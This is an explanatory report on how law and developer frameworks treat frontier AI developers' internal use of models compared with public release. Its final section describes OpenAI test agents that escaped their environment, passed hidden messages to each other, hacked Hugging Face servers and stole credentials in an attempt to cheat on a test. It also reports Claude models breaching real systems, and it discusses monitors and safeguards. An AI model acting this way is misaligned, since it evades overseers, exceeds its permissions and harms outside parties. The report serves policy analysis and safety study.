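# Should frontier AI developers face the same restrictions on internal model use as on public release?

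## What is internal use of a frontier model, and what would "the same restrictions" mean?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Internal use is any use of a model by its own developer, whether by staff or by automated agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision). Public release means making a model available to the public through a product, a programming interface, or a download of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Internal use normally comes first, by weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Yet when Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European frontier AI rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in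 AI Regulation*, they found that most were aimed at systems with outside users.

Researchers often use the term "internal deployment", which is slightly narrower than internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper add that the system must be doing useful work, which excludes systems still under development. Both definitions leave out models that the public can also use. Internal use includes these models, because a developer keeps using them after release and can give them permissions that no customer could.

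### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then shape it into an assistant through post-training. While training continues, they save copies of the weights, called snapshots, and give some to testers and staff. Internal use therefore involves a series of versions of the model. One may be a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do or what users can get from it.

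Testing overlaps with internal use. Until 2026 Anthropic let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It then added a 24-hour review for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes this review, which took place before staff could use the model in coding tools that act on company systems. A small group ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real staff requests to coding agents, looking for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and trying to get it to steal its own weights. The group found no evidence of coherent goals at odds with the developer's and recommended going ahead. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff later used the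 model. Anthropic explained that this behaviour was rare and tended to occur in very long sessions, which a one-day test could not imitate well.

Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced a limited release, which gave access to selected outside organisations but not to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios wrote in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less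 than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a release.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after first using it internally, and released a comparable public model, Fable 5, 105 days after that first use. Such figures measure the internal-public gap, the difference in time or capability between the best model a developer uses and the best it has released. They are easy to misread, because Fable 5 was a new model and Anthropic had no plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Fable 5 scored 161.3 on the company's own capability index and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with widely overlapping error ranges, so the public roughly caught up with what staff had in the spring. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models also reports extensive internal use of Fable 5 before its release, so staff had a head start on that model too.

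The gap may now be growing. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Such a pause lengthens the time a developer has its best model to itself, unless internal use stops as well.

### What developers do with their own models

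Some internal use is only for finding out what a model can do. For most of its human-run tests of biological and chemical danger, Anthropic gave experts a helpful-only version of the new model, because testers learn little about how well a model could answer dangerous questions if it refuses them.

Most of the published figures concern coding by staff. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, which the company thinks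 is also somewhat high.

AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better models, involves more than writing code. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test measures how well a model carries out experiments and doesn't show whether it can choose good ones.

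Developers also use agents for long internal jobs. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged, so one model often checks another's work.

Safety research uses the same tools. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the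 problem and written the scoring rules.

That project was at once safety research, AI R&D and a run of autonomous agents. If a rule restricted one of these and exempted another, someone would have to decide which category the project belonged to. Anthropic reported all of the figures about itself. OpenAI shares the ambition. Kwon and Casper cite its chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

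### Configuration, access and applications

Kwon and Casper find that internal and external use differ in three ways, one of which is configuration, or how the developer sets up the system. Customers get a model with refusal training, content filters and usage limits. The safeguards on internal systems are often weaker, and these systems may also be able to read private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and use other internal AI systems.

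Access concerns what users can change. A customer uses an interface that meters and logs requests. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools, and so could make it cause harm, deliberately or through a careless prompt. Applications are the jobs the system does. Kwon and Casper's examples are automated AI R&D, business strategy based on proprietary information, and analysis of detailed data on user behaviour.

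Their account is conceptual. It draws on published practice and executives' statements, and describes what often happens or can happen. Anthropic's June launch allows a partial check, because the company offered one set of weights in two configurations. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that spot requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Anthropic's launch post said the classifiers intervene in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The two configurations therefore behave alike for most ordinary work and differ on a few dangerous subjects.

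The applications differ more sharply. Fable 5's classifiers also cover frontier model development, such as building the systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it does this to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Meanwhile, its own staff used the same underlying model for their daily research and engineering.

Kwon and Casper contrast internal systems with an external chatbot that cannot run code on company servers. This contrast is slightly out of date, because customers now give released models wide powers over their own systems. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 completed a change across 50 million lines of its code in a day. But customers cannot give a model access to the developer's training runs, safeguards or weights. Some internal use is also monitored. Anthropic runs automated monitoring over its internal sessions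 and found some of Mythos Preview's misconduct this way.

### The kinds of restriction

A rule can require tests before a use begins. The 24-hour review was a voluntary test of this kind. Stix and colleagues want developers to test a highly advanced system for "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, before any internal use. A rule can also require safeguards during use, such as Fable 5's classifiers or the monitoring of internal sessions.

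Other restrictions limit who may use a model and for what. Project Glasswing confined its partners to cybersecurity work, and in October 2026 Anthropic moved to three tiers of access for security professionals. Stix and colleagues propose tiered access for a developer's own employees as well, based on each employee's need and perhaps requiring security clearances.

Disclosure involves timing as much as content. Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using the model. Stix and colleagues propose that developers prepare such a report before internal use and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. Maheshwari and colleagues call for a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. Their guide is meant to fit the reporting duties that California, New York and the European Union already impose.

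A waiting period is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a model for a stated purpose. In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation that include such a period, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Patel (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, one principle would bar a developer, for 60 to 90 days at first, from using a new model to help build a more capable one. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would delay every internal use except safety testing, for 10 days at first and possibly 90 later. The post distinguishes waits that block release, waits that block internal use and waits that block further training. A ban on release alone does not restrict internal use or further training.

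Finally, an outside body may have the power to block a model's use. The US government used such a power on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and restored them on 1 July. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access*, but its terms as reported did not stop American staff from using the models.

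### Three meanings of "the same"

Symmetric restrictions are rules that hold internal use and public release to either the same requirements or the same standard of risk. Some critics of the developers want a third kind of rule, which would ban internal use of any model that developers are not allowed to release.

Identical rules would require the same tests, filters and reports for internal use as for public release. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but applying the rules literally could block necessary testing. If Fable 5's biology filters had applied to everyone at Anthropic, they would have blocked the tests that showed the company why it needed the filters. Any workable version has to exempt testing, as annawang's proposal does. Identical rules can also be too weak. A filter on dangerous questions does little to stop a model from damaging its developer's own systems while doing an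 innocent task, which was the danger that led to the 24-hour review.

A single standard of risk would set how much danger is acceptable but let the measures differ between internal use and public release. A developer might rely on classifiers for the public, and on monitoring, vetting and narrow permissions for its staff. The dangers also differ. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added to its assessment two ways a misaligned model could cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions in major governments. A single standard is difficult to apply because these risks are hard to measure. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusions about capability increasingly rest on subjective judgement. If the developer estimates the risk in both settings, the standard is equal in practice only to the extent that those estimates are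 accurate.

The bluntest of the three is a ban on internal use of any model the developer is not allowed to release. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026), argued that a company which calls for a slowdown and has the best model "should ensure your org can't use it". Howard does not favour a slowdown himself; he was arguing for consistency. Patel's proposal is narrower. It would bar a model from helping to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days, but would allow other internal uses.

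The effect of such a ban depends heavily on its wording. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back from general release, though no rule in its safety framework, its published policy on testing and managing severe risks, required it to. A ban that applied only where a rule forbids release would therefore have left staff free to use the model, while a ban on using any unreleased model would have stopped them on 24 February. The drafters would also have to decide whether "released" applies to a model's weights or to a particular configuration, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights. If releasing the weights in any form is enough, Anthropic's staff could use the model with every filter off from 9 June; if the configuration counts, they could use only what the public got.

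## What do the law and developers' own policies require of internal use and of release?

Three American states now have laws that mention the internal use of frontier models, and all three regulate it less strictly than release. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The laws rely mainly on disclosure and don't require approval for either release or internal use. A developer must tell the public about the risks of a model it releases, but it reports the risks of a model used internally to a state agency, in confidence and often later. The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on the models it covers, but it is unsettled whether those include models that stay inside the company. Much of the rest depends on developers' own safety frameworks.

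### Who and what the state laws cover

The New York and Illinois laws take most of their definitions from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some of the bill's duties apply to every company that trains such a model, but the heavier ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

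The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers dangers that arise entirely inside the company.

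"Deploy" has the narrower meaning of making a model available to a third party, so staff use never counts as deployment, however heavy. A limited release does count, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Many of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company published its report on the model. No report was due yet if they were chiefly evaluating the model, but one arguably was if they were chiefly using it to find flaws in their own software.

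### California: a public report and a confidential summary

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, so in principle a company could publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it.

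A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, several of which concern what happens before a model is released or without a release. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

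So the developer decides what its framework contains, and the state can then enforce those voluntary commitments. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same as for failing to publish a required report, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The risk of a penalty gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. Kwon and Casper identify another weakness in the undefined term "extensively", which could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output.

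The separate reporting duty for internal use is weaker than the one for release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The statute does not list the tests an assessment should include. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

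The legislature made this change deliberately. In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* outlined an earlier version of the bill with a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication". According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, later amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In the final text, the legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold details of a weakness, but the law already lets developers redact published documents on similar grounds.

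SB 53 does not require developers to report to anyone before internal use begins. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. On a quarterly schedule, OpenAI would have filed about two summaries in that time. A developer could also begin internal use and announce the model six weeks later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, before its next summary was due.

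Summaries also become outdated quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system, but if the company's criteria treat each change as minor, the company doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next scheduled disclosure. The office also can't independently check the summaries, because it doesn't receive the underlying test data.

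### Incidents inside the company

California sets the same reporting deadlines for serious incidents whether they involve internal use or release. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state must ask on its reporting form whether the incident was associated with internal use.

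The definition is demanding, however. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The fourth category fits internal use best and requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does. If a model hid a small rule violation from staff and caused no damage, a company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

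Customers don't see an internal model misbehave, so employees are the most likely source of an independent warning. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Engineers outside the safety team have weaker protection under the state's general whistleblower law.

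### New York and Illinois: stricter terms, the same division

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the public report at release and the confidential summary for internal use, and the summary goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas California requires only notice. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

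New York also requires large developers to register. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This duty starts before release and even before internal use, which is unusual among the state requirements. The statement need only give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contact people, so the office learns which companies to watch but not which models they have. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

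The office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. It may also consider additional reporting requirements through regulation, so New York could require more reporting on internal use without passing another law. But Kwon and Casper note that the Act has no whistleblower provisions. It also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

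A model that only staff in San Francisco use might never operate in New York or Illinois, so California's weaker terms could be the only ones that apply to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate their models in all three. That is convincing for released models, which have customers everywhere, but less so for models used only internally.

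Illinois adds an outside audit. The state House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 without amending the Senate's text, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an audit begin a year later. The text gives no later date for the transparency report at release or the summaries of internal-use risk, so these appear to start in 2027. Developers must send the summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, again every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. They must report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The penalties match New York's.

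From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit. For the first time, someone other than the developer will check whether it did what its framework promised about internal use. The auditor examines compliance and internal controls, but the Act does not require it to make its own judgement about whether a particular model was safe to use.

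Federal rules could eventually replace some of these state requirements. In all three states, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, complying with federal requirements can also satisfy the Act's other duties, but only if those requirements include comparable risk mitigation and independent audits.

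### Does the EU AI Act reach a model that never goes on the market?

The EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Whether the Act covers it is disputed because the Act distinguishes between models and systems. An AI system takes inputs and produces outputs, and usually consists of a model joined to an interface and other software. A general-purpose AI model, such as a frontier model, is the trained model itself, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

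Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which on its face describes a company that gives its staff an internal tool. It defines "placing on the market" as the first commercial supply of something on the Union market, whether for distribution or for use. The Act therefore seems to cover an internal system but not the model inside it.

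Pistillo, in a memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, sets out both sides and favours the view that the Act covers internal use. The memorandum's best argument relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. A frontier model needs tools, permissions and an interface before it can do useful work for staff. Once it has them, it is part of a system, and the duties for models apply when staff start to use that system. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the same Gemini models.

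The European Commission has given this argument some support. Its help desk for the Act says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system. The agents that developers run internally to write code would usually fit that description.

Other parts of the text favour excluding internal use. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Under a second statement in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all internal use triggers those duties.

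The Commission's guidance takes this middle position. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through a programming interface, a chatbot or an app store. The last example is using the model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service the company offers to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this condition. Pistillo cites the same guidance as confirming that placing on the market can include internal use, but because of the condition, the guidance supports this claim less strongly than the memorandum suggests.

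Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that runs a customer-facing service behind the scenes clearly qualifies and one that only drafts internal memos does not, but a model used to train the next commercial model is a less clear case. A developer could argue that its current products would keep working without the internal model. A regulator could reply that a model which writes most of the company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, has become essential to making the next product. I think the regulator's reading fits the recital's purpose better, but the Commission has not adopted it.

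Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) noted that the final 2025 guidelines contained no significant explanation of the duties that apply before a model reaches the market, although the Commission's AI Office had promised one. In December 2025, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) still called the question open.

Pistillo also offers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" would include any use in a provider's own business, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between the two phrases. A further argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not those built on general-purpose models, it would oddly regulate a company's weaker internal tools and leave out its most capable ones. Pistillo acknowledges that this result might be consistent with a law whose duties for models are generally lighter than those for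 systems.

Two exclusions for research also affect whether the law covers internal use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work before internal deployment, but no longer applying once staff start using the system. Article 2(6) exempts systems or models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that staff use for both product code and experiments would not qualify, because it has more than one purpose.

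The Act does not define "scientific research", but recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which separates controlled work on less than a tonne of a substance a year from work aimed at developing a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the failure, but not a model that speeds up the training of a commercial successor. The analogy is not binding, and the EU's data protection law uses a broad concept of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development. Apollo Research also accepts that the Commission might exempt some very large-scale research.

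The "own use" must also take place in the Union, for instance by staff in a European office. Article 2 extends the Act to a foreign company if people in the Union use its system's output, which Pistillo thinks could include research results that American staff share with European colleagues. A developer that kept both the model and its results out of Europe would have a good argument that the Act does not apply to it.

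For models that the Act does cover, the general-purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to applying a single standard of risk to internal use and release. Developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they have determined that those risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary expressly defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of risk. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has duties during the months when only staff can use it.

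However, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could treat its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker measures there. The Code also requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly see the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

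### Federal restrictions

Unlike any of these laws, the American government's June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separated users by nationality rather than by whether they worked for the developer. The controls therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the reported terms, American staff could still use both models, but no customer could.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would again treat internal use differently from release. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of the bill's requirement to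 take part, without facing effective enforcement.

### What developers' frameworks restrict

The state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the thresholds in those frameworks matter legally. A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has said it will take further measures. Thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities largely concern what outside users might do with a model, while those for AI R&D concern what the developer itself might do, because it is the most likely to use a model to build a stronger one.

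All three leading developers had an AI R&D threshold by the end of 2025, as Pistillo documents. Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only" researcher at the company, and its higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capabilities. Google DeepMind also had two thresholds, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and the other for automating, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. OpenAI tested for the ability to speed up AI research, including improvements to the system itself.

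The frameworks differed in when a threshold took effect. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards for a "High" capability before deployment, and for a "Critical" capability during development as well. The High threshold therefore mainly restricted release, while the Critical threshold applied even if OpenAI never released the model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would extend the safety reviews it conducted before external launches to large internal deployments of models that had reached its AI R&D thresholds.

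A framework can also leave much to the developer's discretion. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from the public and to review it before staff used it. Skipping both steps would have brought legal penalties for breaking a framework only if Anthropic had already committed to them in writing. The same applies to the 14-day waiting period it has since proposed.

### Obligations side by side

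The penalties in the first column apply to large frontier developers.

| Rule | Release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature; up to $1 million per violation | Public transparency report before or at deployment; incident reports within 15 days | Framework must address internal risk; confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incident reports within 15 days |
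| RAISE Act, New York State Legislature; up to $1 million, then $3 million; in force January 2027 | Public transparency report before or at deployment; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Framework must address internal risk; confidential summaries to the Department of Financial Services every three months unless it agrees otherwise; incident reports within 72 hours; registration |
| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly; up to $1 million, then $3 million; in force January 2027 | Public transparency report before or at deployment; incident reports within 72 hours; registration; annual audit from 2028 | Confidential summaries to the emergency management agency, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours; registration; framework and annual audit from 2028 |
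| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models apply; signatories submit a detailed Model Report and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | Disputed if the model never reaches the market; if the Act applies, signatories must find the risk of use acceptable, but the Model Report is tied to market placement |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals; Anthropic suspended both models for all users until 1 July | No access for foreign employees; no reported bar on American staff |
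| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Safeguards before deployment at "High" capability | Safeguards during development at "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Safety review before external launch once a model reaches a threshold | Safety review before large internal deployments at the AI R&D thresholds |

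## What has gone wrong with models used only inside their developers?

The best-documented failure of internal use happened during safety testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it applies when customers use its models.

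### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to training runs two months earlier, in May, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another on an internal software service. The agents could not finish some tasks with the tools available, and used the notes to ask for missing files. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not grasp their significance.

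On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and found that agents were using the service to pass messages and reach other systems. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and it continued until the agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

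The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The independent evaluator METR (2026), which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, so most never joined in. Some that found the board judged the activity unethical and left.

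The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere. Most already had the right answer, but some had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the answer alone would not earn a pass. OpenAI's version of the test had no check beyond the answer, so the attack did not raise their scores. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed to the cheating. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

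Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before either company had connected it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. An alert on 19 July about agents inside OpenAI's own network finally led it to stop the tests. OpenAI linked the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

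### The safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI turned off its cyber filters to measure the most a model could do, but the test also lacked other protections that customers get. Customers' agents run with standing instructions to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later added its production instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also offers customers "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

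OpenAI also monitors chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Before July, it monitored them in many major training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

All of these estimates come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. OpenAI also improved the monitoring system after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so the July version might have done worse. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they could not settle the matter for the whole period.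 Still, the case for monitoring is strong. Staff had already noticed the agents' messages in late May and again after the security alert of 27 June, so the activity was detectable, and the agent reasoning that OpenAI has published is often explicit about breaking into other companies' systems.

The filters are harder to judge. OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so the filters would have prevented the break-in only by blocking the test itself, even for agents that stayed within their task. Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, since it leaves the model's abilities as they are and lets staff intervene when an agent goes beyond its task.

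OpenAI has since changed its rules to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that also took part in the attack. The requirement applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. If a severe alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

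*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary. OpenAI's own findings partly support this. The company reviewed training records and found that elaborate cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them. Safeguards during use might have caught this behaviour in July, but they would not have stopped the model from learning it.

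### Tests that reached other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September it added a fourth. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environments connected. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

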